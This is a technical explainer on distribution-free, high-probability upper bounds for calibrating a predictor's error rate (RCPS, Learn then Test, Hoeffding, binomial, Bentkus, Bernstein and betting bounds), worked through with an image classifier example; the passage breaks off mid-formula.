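# High-probability upper bounds on measured error as a way to guarantee a predictor's error rate

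## What does it mean to guarantee a predictor's error rate?

A predictor's error rate is the share of new cases that it gets wrong. A developer cannot observe this rate directly and can only estimate it by counting mistakes on a finite set of labelled examples. High-probability risk control is a family of statistical methods that use these examples to choose a setting of the predictor whose true error rate is likely to stay within a limit. The developer picks both the limit and the tolerable chance of exceeding it. The method then computes an upper confidence bound from the labelled examples, which is a number that is at least as large as the true error rate with high probability. A setting qualifies only if this bound, and not just the measured error, is below the limit.

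The methods assume nothing about how the predictor works or how good it is, so they apply to a neural network as well as to a two-line formula. A poor predictor can have the same guarantee as a good one, but its answers will be vaguer.

### One image classifier

A neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes outputs a score for every class for each photograph. The scores are positive and sum to one, but it is risky to read them as probabilities, because a class with a score of 0.9 may not be right nine times in ten. Networks tend to overfit their training data, and *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason why the scores are unreliable even on new data of the same kind.

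*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) introduces the subject with such a classifier and pictures of fox squirrels. The system returns a *prediction set* instead of the single top class. The set contains every class whose score is at least 1−λ, where λ is the *threshold*. Suppose a photograph gets 0.55 for fox squirrel, 0.30 for grey squirrel, 0.08 for marmot and close to zero for every other class. At λ = 0.5 the system returns only fox squirrel. At λ = 0.75 it adds grey squirrel, and at λ = 0.95 it adds marmot. At λ = 1 it returns all thousand classes, a set that always contains the correct class but is useless. Raising λ can add classes but never removes one, so the sets are *nested*.

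The *loss* is a number that measures how bad one prediction is. For this classifier, it is 1 when the set omits the true class and 0 when the set includes it. Different losses suit different tasks. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of brain scans, where the loss is 100 if the set leaves out "stroke" when the patient has had one, and 0.1 if it wrongly leaves out "normal". Dividing by 100 brings these losses into the range from 0 to 1.

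The *risk*, R(λ), is the expected loss on a new photograph from the same source when the threshold is λ. With the 0-or-1 loss it is simply the true error rate, and one minus the risk is the *coverage*, the share of photographs whose set contains the true class. R(λ) is a fixed curve that nobody can see. To estimate it, the developer holds back a *calibration set* of n labelled photographs from training and averages the losses on them. That average is the *empirical risk*:

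R̂(λ) = (L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / n,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on the i-th calibration photograph. Throughout the running example n is 1,000. If the set at λ = 0.75 lacks the true class for 100 of the 1,000 photographs, the empirical risk there is 10%.

The estimate applies to future photographs only if the calibration photographs resemble them. The usual assumption is that the data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every example comes from the same source and no example influences another. A weaker assumption is that they are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the whole collection. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, works with i.i.d. data and notes that many of the results also hold for exchangeable data. Bates and colleagues remark that the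 network's training data may come from an entirely different source, since only the calibration data and the future data need to match.

The user sets the remaining two numbers in advance. The *risk limit*, α, is the highest risk the user will accept. The *failure probability*, δ, is the highest chance of exceeding that limit that the user will accept. In the running example, both are 10%. Bates and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative value for δ, while α depends on what the loss measures.

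### Why measured error is not enough

The obvious procedure, lowering λ to shrink the sets until the empirical risk reaches 10%, can select a threshold whose true error rate is above 10%. At a threshold whose true error rate is exactly 10%, the number of misses among 1,000 calibration photographs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in ten. The mean is 100, the standard deviation is about 9.5, and the chance of 100 misses or fewer is 53%. A threshold with a true error rate of 11% has an empirical risk of 10% or less in about 17% of calibration sets, and one with a true error rate of 12% does in roughly 3%.

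Those odds apply to a threshold that the developer fixed before looking at the data. They change if the developer searches for the threshold that gives the smallest passing sets. At the borderline threshold, λ*, the true error rate is exactly 10%. Because the sets are nested, every smaller threshold misses all the photographs that λ* misses, and perhaps more. If λ* shows more than 100 misses, no smaller threshold can pass, and the search stops safely at or above λ*. If λ* shows 100 or fewer, the search will generally continue to a smaller threshold, where the true error rate is above 10%. The search therefore fails in about 53% of calibration sets, however good the classifier is, compared with a 17% chance of being fooled for the developer who tested one bad threshold.

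Nesting limits the chance of failure to about one half. When settings are not nested, each one adds another chance of a low measured error through luck. Suppose that a developer tries twenty unrelated settings, all with a true error rate of 11%, and that their measured errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them shows 10% or less is about 98%. The settings of a real model share many of their mistakes, which lowers that figure, but adding candidates still makes it more likely that the best measurement is due to luck, which is called the *selection effect*.

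In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) compared two ways of choosing a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained twelve versions of a simple classifier, set both the risk limit and the allowed failure probability to 20%, and redrew the calibration data 100 times. The version with the lowest measured error exceeded the risk limit in 53% of runs. The version chosen by Learn then Test (LTT), a procedure that accepts a version only when its measured error is too low to attribute to chance, exceeded it in 3%.

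In this experiment, LTT also chose the version with the lowest measured error among those it had accepted, and that version is always the easiest to accept. Whenever LTT accepted anything, it should therefore have chosen the same version as the rule that simply takes the lowest measured error, so the gap has to come from runs in which LTT accepted nothing. The 53% is also surprising given the one run that Farzaneh and Simeone print in full. In that run, with 10,000 calibration images, the best versions measured about 16% error, far enough under 20% that taking the lowest should be safe nearly every time. The experiment is better evidence for the value of a procedure that can return nothing than for the size of the selection effect. The binomial arithmetic is stronger evidence for that size.

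### The guarantee and how to read it

What the developer wants is a rule for choosing the threshold such that

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1−δ.

The hat on λ means that the rule computed this threshold from the calibration set. A different thousand photographs would have produced a different λ̂, and with it a different true risk R(λ̂). *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) states explicitly that the probability P is over the random sampling of the n calibration examples.

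If a hundred teams with the same network each collect their own 1,000 photographs from the same source and apply the same rule with α and δ at 10%, we should expect at most about ten of them to deploy a threshold whose true error rate is above 10%. Each team's threshold either meets the limit or does not, and the team cannot tell which, so the 90% describes the rule rather than any one threshold.

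The guarantee involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The risk limit α is the highest acceptable error rate over future photographs. The failure probability δ is the chance of drawing a calibration set that yields a predictor exceeding that limit. Park and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration examples, the set for a new input contains the true label with probability at least 1−α. A related method, conformal risk control, has no separate δ and keeps the expected loss below α only on average over calibration sets.

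The guarantee does not limit how far the risk can exceed α in the unlucky draws. With 1,000 examples and a 0-or-1 loss, the excess is usually less than a percentage point, but that follows from the binomial distribution, not from the formula. The chosen setting is also not necessarily the best one, and some systems have no acceptable setting. The image classifier always has one, because at λ = 1 it returns every class and its risk is zero. Where no setting is safe by construction, Angelopoulos and colleagues allow the procedure to return no setting.

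A more serious gap, for most users, is that R(λ) is an average over all the photographs the source produces, so a bound on it guarantees nothing about any single photograph. A doctor who uses a guaranteed system to read one scan cannot conclude that this patient's set has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis. Hulsman describes the stronger property, coverage for each possible input, and reports that for numerical predictions no method can achieve it with finite prediction sets without further assumptions about the data.

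Subgroups can have high error rates for the same reason. Suppose one photograph in ten was taken at night, and the sets miss the true class for 55% of the night photographs and 5% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%, which meets the limit. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple rule of keeping every class whose score is above a cut-off gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to miss too often on hard subgroups and too rarely on easy ones. Anyone who needs a 10% limit for the night photographs needs a separate guarantee for them.

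### From tolerance regions to Learn then Test

The two-layer statement is older than machine learning. A manufacturer wants limits within which, say, 95% of a product's measurements will fall, and often has no reason to believe that the measurements follow a bell curve. In the 1930s the statistician Samuel Wilks learned of the work of Walter Shewhart, who had founded statistical quality control at Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, 2008), Wilks laid the foundations of the theory of these "tolerance limits" in 1941 in response to a need that Shewhart had expressed.

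Wilks used the sorted observations themselves as the limits. For example, the largest of n measurements can serve as an upper limit for at least 95% of the population. For a continuous measurement, this limit fails only if all n observations fall in the lowest 95% of the population, which has probability 0.95ⁿ whatever shape the population has. With 59 observations, that probability is just under 5%, so the largest is an upper limit for at least 95% of the population with probability at least 95%. An interval or set with a property of this kind is called a *tolerance region*. According to Hulsman, Abraham Wald extended the construction to several measurements at once in 1943, and John Tukey extended it to regions of general shape in 1947. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the original version as simple, recently popular in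 the nuclear industry, and a good fit with established regulation there.

Tolerance limits can be applied to predictors as well as to manufactured parts. Each of the 1,000 calibration photographs has a smallest λ at which its prediction set contains the true class. An upper tolerance limit for these values is a threshold at which the prediction set will contain the true class for most future photographs. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), Vladimir Vovk applied Wilks's limits to the scores of the calibration examples in conformal prediction, a method of attaching prediction sets to any model.

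Deep learning researchers began using high-probability guarantees a few years later, at first for a different purpose. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) built a classifier that declines to answer when its score is too low. They chose the cut-off so that the error rate among the answered inputs stays under a target with probability at least 1−δ. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they counted an answer as an error if the true class was not among the network's five best guesses. They guaranteed 2% error with probability 99.9% while answering almost 60% of the test images.

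In 2020, Park and colleagues called their prediction sets "PAC confidence sets", after the term "probably approximately correct" from learning theory, in which "approximately" corresponds to α and "probably" to δ. They wrote that their theorem can be shown, with some work, to be equivalent to one of Vovk's. They added an efficient algorithm and a way to prepare a deep network's scores for it.

All of these results concern errors that either happen or do not. In 2021, Bates and colleagues extended the guarantee to any loss that cannot grow as the sets grow, such as one that depends on how serious a missed diagnosis is. They called a set-valued predictor whose risk is at most α with probability at least 1−δ a *risk-controlling prediction set* (RCPS). With the 0-or-1 loss, an RCPS is a tolerance region, and Hulsman showed that Bates and colleagues' procedure then yields the same prediction sets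 as the conformal version of Wilks's method. Requiring that the loss never grow as the sets grow excludes many quantities that developers care about, such as the share of false alarms among the labels that a system returns. Angelopoulos and colleagues removed this restriction with LTT, which treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test. Their paper first circulated in 2021, and the final version appeared in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2025).

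## How does a confidence bound on measured error choose a threshold?

If a developer deploys the smallest prediction sets with a measured error of 10%, their true error rate will exceed 10% about half the time. To make this less likely, the developer can require a lower measured error and use a confidence bound to determine how much lower. Bates and colleagues named this procedure upper confidence bound calibration, and the resulting predictor is a risk-controlling prediction set (RCPS).

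### The procedure

The prediction sets must be nested, and the loss must never rise when a set grows. Suitable losses include the 0-or-1 loss for omitting the true class and, when a photograph shows several objects, the share of them that the set omits. With nested sets and such a loss, the loss on each photograph never rises as λ increases, so the risk R(λ) never rises either. The developer wants the smallest λ at which R(λ) is at most α.

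The developer also needs an upper confidence bound at each threshold, written R̂⁺(λ), that satisfies

P(R(λ) ≤ R̂⁺(λ)) ≥ 1−δ.

This bound is *pointwise*, meaning it holds with probability 1−δ at any one threshold chosen before seeing the data. The probability that it holds at all thresholds at once may be lower. On the same calibration set, the bound can be correct at λ = 0.7 and too low at λ = 0.8.

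The procedure then has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network and choose α and δ, all before looking at the calibration set.
2. Measure the empirical risk on the calibration set at each λ and compute R̂⁺(λ).
3. Start at the largest λ and move down for as long as the bound stays below α.
4. Deploy the smallest λ reached in this way. If the bound is not below α even at the largest λ, deploy the largest λ.

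In symbols, the chosen threshold is

λ̂ = inf {λ : R̂⁺(λ′) < α for every λ′ ≥ λ},

where "inf" means the lower end of the range of thresholds that pass. The condition on every larger λ′ makes no difference if the bound is simply the empirical risk plus a constant, because such a bound falls steadily along with the empirical risk. It matters for bounds that also use the measured spread of the losses. Those can dip below α at one threshold and be above it again at a slightly larger one, and the condition prevents the developer from picking the isolated dip.

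When a larger threshold means more errors, the developer reverses the rule above and takes the largest threshold whose bound meets the limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies this version to the alarm threshold of a monitor for large language models.

### The calculation for 1,000 photographs

The simplest bound comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For independent losses between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n of them falls short of its expected value by x or more is at most exp(−2nx²). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for x gives a margin that the developer adds to the empirical risk:

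R̂⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, ln(1/δ) is about 2.303 and the margin is √(2.303/2000), or about 0.034. The bound is below 10% only when the empirical risk is below about 6.6%, so the set can omit the true class for at most 66 of the 1,000 calibration photographs. The bound is 9.99% at 66 misses and 10.09% at 67.

The developer can find λ̂ by sorting instead of scanning thresholds one at a time. For each calibration photograph, the smallest λ that includes the true class in the set is one minus that class's score. The developer sorts these 1,000 values from smallest to largest and takes the 934th, which leaves 66 photographs (barring ties) whose true class would need a larger λ. The naive rule allows 100 misses, so it takes the 900th value and fails half the time. In this example, taking the value 34 places higher is enough to give the guarantee.

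A developer who divides the losses by a constant to fit them between 0 and 1, as in the brain-scan example, must divide α by the same constant.

### Why the chosen threshold is safe

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* argues in one sentence that the true risk lies below the bound with probability at least 1−δ, so any threshold the rule selects has the same guarantee. The conclusion is correct, but it needs a further argument, because the bound holds with that probability at a threshold fixed in advance. The developer instead picks λ̂ because its bound came out low, and low bounds are more likely than others to be wrong.

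Bates and colleagues prove in a few lines that R(λ̂) ≤ α with probability at least 1−δ. Their theorem assumes i.i.d. data, nested sets, a loss that never rises as the sets grow, a valid pointwise bound and a continuous risk curve.

Let λ* be the smallest threshold whose true risk is at most α. If every threshold is safe, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the true risk at λ* is exactly α, because the risk curve has no jumps. λ* is unknown but fixed. It depends on the network and the source of the photographs, but not on which thousand photographs the developer collected.

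Now suppose that the procedure fails, so that the true risk at λ̂ is above α. Since risk never rises with λ, the chosen λ̂ must be smaller than λ*. The developer moved down from the largest threshold and so must have passed λ* on the way, which was possible only if the bound there was below α. This gives

R̂⁺(λ*) < α = R(λ*).

The procedure can fail only if the upper bound at λ* is lower than the true risk at λ*. For a valid pointwise bound, this happens with probability at most δ, so the procedure fails with probability at most δ.

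Suppose that λ* is 0.8 in the running example. The developer can deploy a threshold below 0.8 only after seeing 66 or fewer misses at 0.8, where the expected number is 100. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the chance of this is at most 10%. The binomial probability is about 1 in 10,000, so Hoeffding's margin is far more cautious than the user asked for. It has to be wide enough for any error rate, including 50%, where the standard deviation of the number of misses in 1,000 is about 16, compared with 9.5 at an error rate of 10%. Sharper bounds allow more misses with the same guarantee, and the same proof applies to them.

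### Why searching over thresholds needs no correction

A developer who tries many settings and keeps the best one normally has to correct the bound for the search. One standard correction is to divide δ among the candidates. With 100 candidate thresholds, each would get a failure probability of 0.1%, the Hoeffding margin would grow from 0.034 to 0.059, and the number of acceptable misses would fall from 66 to 41. A finer grid of thresholds would widen the margin further.

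The proof needs the bound to hold only at λ*, because the unsafe thresholds all lie on the same side of it. The developer cannot reach any of them without first passing λ*, so a correct bound there protects against all of them, however fine the grid is. Bates and colleagues write that without monotone risk they would have needed a result on the empirical risk at all thresholds together.

For monotone losses, Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues proved in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) that a margin of √(ln(e/δ)/2n), where e ≈ 2.718, holds at every threshold simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ. In the running example that margin is about 0.041, which would lower the acceptable empirical risk from 6.6% to 5.9%. They also note that the factor e is unnecessary when the loss is 0 or 1, as it is for the image classifier. The margin is then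 0.034, the same as that of Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest pointwise bound. The practical advantage of needing only a pointwise bound is that the developer can replace Hoeffding's inequality with a bound that is much sharper at error rates near 10%.

If the risk can rise as well as fall as the threshold changes, an unsafe threshold may look safe when judged on its own. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, discuss a trial that should enrol only patients with at most a 10% chance of an adverse event within three months. The event rate among the selected patients need not fall steadily as the selection becomes stricter. They warn that pointwise confidence intervals give no guarantee for a threshold that the investigator picked by comparing many. Testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the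 first failure can restore the guarantee, even when the risk does not change steadily. Hulsman observes that on a grid of thresholds the RCPS procedure is essentially this kind of test, run from large λ to small.

### Searches that do need a correction

The exemption covers only the search for λ along one nested family, with one risk limit and one calibration set.

A pointwise bound is guaranteed only at a point chosen independently of the calibration data. Because λ* depends on α, choosing α after seeing what is achievable makes λ* depend on the data too, and the guarantee no longer applies. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much this matters on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs labeled with up to 80 kinds of object. In 20,000 simulated draws of the calibration set, they picked the threshold with the smallest sum of measured false negative and false positive rates, then used the pointwise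 bound at that threshold as the risk limit, as if they had set it in advance. With δ at 10%, the true false negative rate exceeded the limit in 14% of draws, with either 300 or 500 calibration photographs. That excess is modest, but they tested only one way of choosing α, and the theorem doesn't limit how large the excess could be with others. A developer who wants to choose α after seeing the data can use a simultaneous bound, which remains valid however the threshold is picked.

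Comparing several networks on the same calibration set also needs a correction, because each network has its own λ*. *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (Fotias, 2026) uses the same kind of calibration for sets of candidate scientific explanations, and divides the failure probability among families of rules but not among the thresholds within a family. A developer who calibrates five networks and keeps the one with the smallest sets could give each a failure probability of 2%. The Hoeffding margin would then be 0.044, and each network could have at most 55 misses at its chosen threshold.

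Repeated calibration over time raises the same problem. If labels keep arriving and the developer recomputes λ̂ each week on the growing calibration set, the theorem covers each week's threshold separately, but the chance that at least one of them is unsafe can be higher than δ. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) show that, under mild conditions, the usual margins for a fixed sample size let the true error rate exceed the limit infinitely often as data keep arriving. Their wider margin covers all sample sizes at once. Like the proof above, their argument requires the measured risk to be reliable at only one threshold, but now at every sample size.

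### Jumps in the risk curve

The theorem assumes that R(λ) is continuous, and the proof uses this to show that the risk at λ* is exactly α. Real risk curves can jump, for example when the network rounds its scores to one decimal place and the true class of many photographs enters the set at the same λ. Suppose the true error rate is 12% just below λ = 0.8 and 9% at 0.8 and above. Then λ* is 0.8, but the risk there is 9%, not α. A bound of 9.5% at 0.8 would be correct and below the limit, so the developer could pass λ* without any mistake in the bound, and the last step of the proof would fail.

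Bates and colleagues remark that minor modifications remove the continuity assumption, and later papers write them out. For a finite grid of thresholds, Fotias replaces λ* with the largest threshold on the grid whose true risk is above α. A developer who deploys an unsafe threshold must also have found a bound below α at this grid point, which again has probability at most δ because the true risk there is above α. A developer who searches a finite list of candidate thresholds therefore doesn't need continuity.

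For a continuous range of thresholds, Hultberg and colleagues construct an artificial loss whose expected value is exactly α. It is a weighted average of the loss at λ* and the loss just below it. For example, if α is 10% and the risk jumps between 9% and 12% at λ*, the average puts two-thirds of the weight on the loss with 9% risk and one-third on the loss with 12% risk. The rest of the argument can then use this loss in place of the real one.

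### The need for a safe fallback

Bates and colleagues also assume that some setting, λ_max, has a risk of zero, as λ = 1 does for the image classifier. This assumption ensures that a safe threshold exists and gives the developer a setting to deploy when the bound is not below α at any threshold.

If the calibration set is too small, the network has to return every class for every new photograph, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. With α and δ at 10%, the Hoeffding margin alone is larger than 10% if there are 115 or fewer calibration photographs, so this happens even if the network makes no mistakes on them.

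The proof requires only a setting whose risk is known to be at most α, and the risk at that setting need not be zero. Some systems have no such setting. For example, if a classifier can show at most five classes and misses the true class on 14% of photographs even when it shows five, no threshold λ can meet a limit of 10%. The largest λ is then not a safe default, so the developer must be prepared to deploy nothing if no threshold passes.

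### Poor models and unfamiliar training data

The proof does not depend on the quality of the network. It needs a family of nested sets, which any scores produce. A worse network has a higher risk curve, so λ* is larger and the developer stops at a larger threshold, but by the same argument the developer still rarely goes below λ*.

In the extreme case, the scores are random noise. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that conformal prediction sets then contain a random sample of the labels, large enough to include the true one as often as required. The same is true here. The true class is no more likely to enter the set than any other class, so to miss it on only 66 of 1,000 calibration photographs, the sets must contain about 934 of the 1,000 classes on average. A user who looked only at the guarantee could not tell this system from an excellent one, so the guarantee is of little use without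 a report of the set sizes. Developers can also test their code with random predictors. *Getting started with risk control*, part of the documentation for MAPIE, a Python library that implements RCPS, links to a notebook that checks risk-control guarantees with a random classifier and synthetic data.

The proof does not depend on the training data either, so they can come from a different source. A network trained on studio photographs will probably need larger sets for pictures from mobile phones, which again makes the sets less useful. The guarantee fails, however, if the developer trains or adjusts the network on the calibration photographs. The network would then make fewer mistakes on them than on new photographs, and the empirical risk would be too low by an amount that the margin does not cover.

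## Which confidence bound should be used, and how tight is each?

With Hoeffding's margin, the developer can accept at most 66 misses among the 1,000 calibration photographs. With an exact calculation, the developer can accept 87 under the same guarantee. The developer needs no new labels to accept the extra 21 misses, and can then deploy a smaller threshold with smaller prediction sets. The best formula depends on whether the loss is always 0 or 1, whether it can take values in between, and whether it has a maximum.

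### Turning a tail probability into an upper bound

Suppose that at one fixed threshold the sets miss 87 of the 1,000 photographs. The chance of 87 or fewer misses would be about 1% if the true error rate were 11%, and about 21% if it were 9.5%. This chance falls as the assumed rate rises, reaching 10% at a rate of about 9.95%. A developer who tolerates a 10% failure probability rules out any higher rate, because the chance of so few misses would be below 10%. The upper confidence bound is therefore about 9.95%.

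The same recipe works with any formula that limits how often the empirical risk comes out low. Write R for the true risk at the fixed threshold, R̂ for the empirical risk, and g(t; R) for a number that is at least P(R̂ ≤ t) when the true risk is R. The bound is the largest R that the data do not rule out:

R̂⁺ = sup {R : g(R̂; R) ≥ δ},

where "sup" means the upper end of the range. Bates and colleagues prove that this is valid in a few lines. If R̂⁺ is below the true risk, then g(R̂; R) at the true risk must be less than δ. That happens only when R̂ lands among its own lowest values, a region with total probability at most δ.

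g(R̂; α) is also a *p-value* for the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α: when the hypothesis is true, the p-value is at or below any level u with probability at most u. Angelopoulos and Bates give the simplest case, exp(−2n(α − R̂)²) for R̂ below α. In the running example, this p-value is 9.9% at 66 misses and 11.3% at 67, so it gives the same cut-off as the Hoeffding bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues use p-values of this kind in Learn then Test, so a sharper tail formula helps there too.

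### When the loss is 0 or 1

With a 0-or-1 loss and independent examples, the number of misses has a binomial distribution, and the developer can use the binomial probability itself as g. This gives the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, which was published in 1934 and needs no assumption beyond i.i.d. data. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, writes the bound for S misses among n examples as the 1−δ quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters S+1 and n−S, which most statistical software can evaluate in one line.

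If the classifier's true error rate is exactly 10%, about 9.2% of calibration sets will have 87 misses or fewer, and about 11.2% will have 88 or fewer. The developer can therefore accept up to 87 misses. No rule based only on the number of misses can accept 88 and still keep the failure probability at or below 10%.

The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, but misses come in whole numbers, so the probability that the bound fails is usually somewhat less than δ. Here it is 9.2%, while δ is 10%. Basu states that the bound holds with probability exactly 1−δ, which is a common misreading of the word "exact".

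### When the loss can lie between 0 and 1

Many losses are not binary. If a photograph shows five objects and the prediction set omits two, the loss is 0.4. The average of such losses doesn't follow a standard distribution, so the developer needs a bound on its tail probability that holds for every distribution of losses between 0 and 1.

Hoeffding's method bounds the probability that the average loss is at most t. For any positive number s, this happens exactly when exp(−s(L₁ + … + Lₙ)) is at least exp(−snt). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with mean m is at least c with probability at most m/c, so the probability is at most the mean of exp(−s(L₁ + … + Lₙ)) divided by exp(−snt). Because the losses are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, one per example.

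Each factor is at most 1 − R + R·exp(−s), which is its value for a biased coin that gives loss 1 with probability R and loss 0 otherwise. This is because the exponential curve is convex, so between 0 and 1 it lies below the straight line joining its values at those two points. Moving probability from the middle of the range to the two ends, with the mean unchanged, can therefore only increase the factor.

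The last step is to pick the s that gives the smallest limit, which yields

P(R̂ ≤ t) ≤ exp(−n·h(t, R)), where h(t, R) = t ln(t/R) + (1−t) ln((1−t)/(1−R)),

for t below R. The quantity h is the *relative entropy* between two biased coins, a measure of how easily data can tell them apart. Inverting this formula gives the sharper Hoeffding bound. It accepts 80 misses in the running example, where the formula gives 9.4%, but not 81, where it gives 11.9%.

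The simple version follows because h(t, R) is never smaller than 2(t−R)². Using 2(t−R)² instead makes the margin a constant that can be computed by hand, but the resulting bound is much looser at low error rates. At a true rate of 10%, the relative-entropy formula limits the chance of 66 misses or fewer to 0.07%, compared with 9.9% for the simple one.

If coin flips are the worst case, one might hope to use the binomial probability directly for every loss between 0 and 1. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, showed that this is correct up to a constant factor. For independent losses between 0 and 1 with mean R,

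P(R̂ ≤ t) ≤ e · P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ ⌈nt⌉),

where e ≈ 2.718 and ⌈nt⌉ is nt rounded up to a whole number. In the running example this accepts 82 misses, because e times the binomial probability is 8.2% at 82 and 10.5% at 83.

A better constant would help little, since lowering the factor to 2 would raise the limit only from 82 misses to 84. Bentkus shows that the factor cannot be smaller than 2 in a more general setting, where each loss may depend on earlier ones. He describes finding the best factor for independent losses as a very difficult problem.

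Bates and colleagues take the smaller of the two formulas and call the result the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. The relative-entropy formula is smaller when misses are very rare, and the binomial formula is smaller in the running example. Taking the minimum is valid because both formulas are upper bounds on the same probability.

### Using the measured spread of the losses

The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is valid for losses between 0 and 1, but it is loose when they vary much less than a loss that is always 0 or 1 with the same mean. Suppose a network outlines tumours on scans, and the loss is the share of the tumour that the outline leaves out. Most outlines might leave out between 0% and 20%, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A loss that is always 0 or 1 with the same mean has a standard deviation of 30 points. The bound allows for this larger spread, although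 the average of 1,000 tumour losses has only a third of the corresponding standard error.

Bennett's inequality uses the variance. If V is the true variance of the loss, then with probability at least 1−δ

R ≤ R̂ + √(2V ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

In the image example the variance at an error rate of 10% is 0.09, and a developer who knew this could accept 78 misses. In practice the developer has only the sample variance, σ̂². Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version that uses it:

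R̂⁺ = R̂ + σ̂ √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)).

The proof assigns half of δ to the chance that Bennett's inequality fails and half to the chance that the sample standard deviation is too far below the true one, so ln(2/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). The final term allows for an underestimated standard deviation. It does not depend on σ̂ and shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

For the image classifier, the allowance alone is 0.7 percentage points, and the bound accepts only 72 misses. It is tighter than simple Hoeffding but looser than every other formula so far. For the tumour outlines, the empirical Bernstein bound is tighter than both simple Hoeffding and Hoeffding–Bentkus. With 1,000 scans and a 10% limit on the average share left out, it accepts a measured average of up to about 8.5%, compared with about 8.2% for Hoeffding–Bentkus and below 6.6% for simple Hoeffding.

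It can also lose to simple Hoeffding. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out when. With L = ln(2/δ), the Bernstein bound is at most as large as the Hoeffding bound if and only if

σ̂² ≤ (n/2L) · (√(L/2n) − 7L/(3(n−1)))²,

provided that the expression in the large brackets is positive. At δ = 10% this requires at least 35 examples. With fewer, Bernstein loses even if every loss is identical.

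Kotte uses a Hoeffding margin with ln(2/δ) in it, which is wider than the one-sided margin in the running example. For the variance-based bound to be tighter than the one-sided margin, the developer needs at least 45 examples. With 1,000 examples, the sample variance σ̂² has to be below about 0.12, which for a 0-or-1 loss means a measured error rate below about 14%. As n grows, the cut-off for σ̂² at δ = 10% rises only to about 0.19, so simple Hoeffding remains tighter for error rates between roughly 26% and 74%.

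Kotte also compared the bounds on language models that extract names from text, fill in structured records, answer questions and classify inputs. At strict risk limits, Hoeffding certified a usable threshold in 51 of 716 configurations and Bernstein in 72. The variance condition held in 99.6% of the cases where Hoeffding certified a threshold, but in only 40.7% of all candidate cases. At looser limits, the candidates included more error-prone outputs, whose losses varied more, and Hoeffding did better than Bernstein where the condition failed.

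### Betting against a high risk

The formulas above summarise the losses by their average, and sometimes their variance, and apply a fixed inequality. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, instead go through the losses one at a time and imagine a bettor who bets against a claimed risk. The bettor is unlikely to grow rich if the claim is true, so the developer can reject the claim if the bettor does.

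Take a claimed risk R, and let the bettor start with a wealth of 1. Before each loss Lᵢ is revealed, the bettor chooses a stake νᵢ between 0 and 1, using only the earlier losses. The loss then multiplies the wealth by 1 − νᵢ(Lᵢ − R). A loss below R makes money and a loss above R costs money. After i losses the wealth is

Kᵢ(R) = (1 − ν₁(L₁ − R)) × … × (1 − νᵢ(Lᵢ − R)).

If the true risk is R, each multiplier averages 1 whatever the stake, so the bettor cannot expect to gain with any strategy. If it is above R, the bettor can expect to lose or at best break even. A process is called a *supermartingale* if its expected next value is never above its present value, and a *martingale* if the two are always equal.

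By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With δ at 10%, the bettor in such a game has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by ten. Markov's inequality would give the same limit only for the wealth at the end of the game.

The upper confidence bound is the smallest claimed risk against which the bettor succeeds:

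R̂⁺ = inf {R ≥ 0 : max Kᵢ(R) > 1/δ},

where the maximum is over i from 1 to n. Bates and colleagues adapted this one-sided version from the original two-sided interval and call it the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas (WSR) bound. The proof uses the fact that wealth increases with R, because a higher claimed risk makes every bet more favourable. If R̂⁺ came out below the true risk, the bettor playing against the true risk must also have passed 1/δ, and Ville's inequality gives this a probability of at most δ.

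Any rule for the stakes keeps the guarantee, as long as it does not look ahead. A good rule stakes more when the losses vary little. Bates and colleagues use

νᵢ = min {1, √(2 ln(1/δ) / (n σ̂²ᵢ₋₁))},

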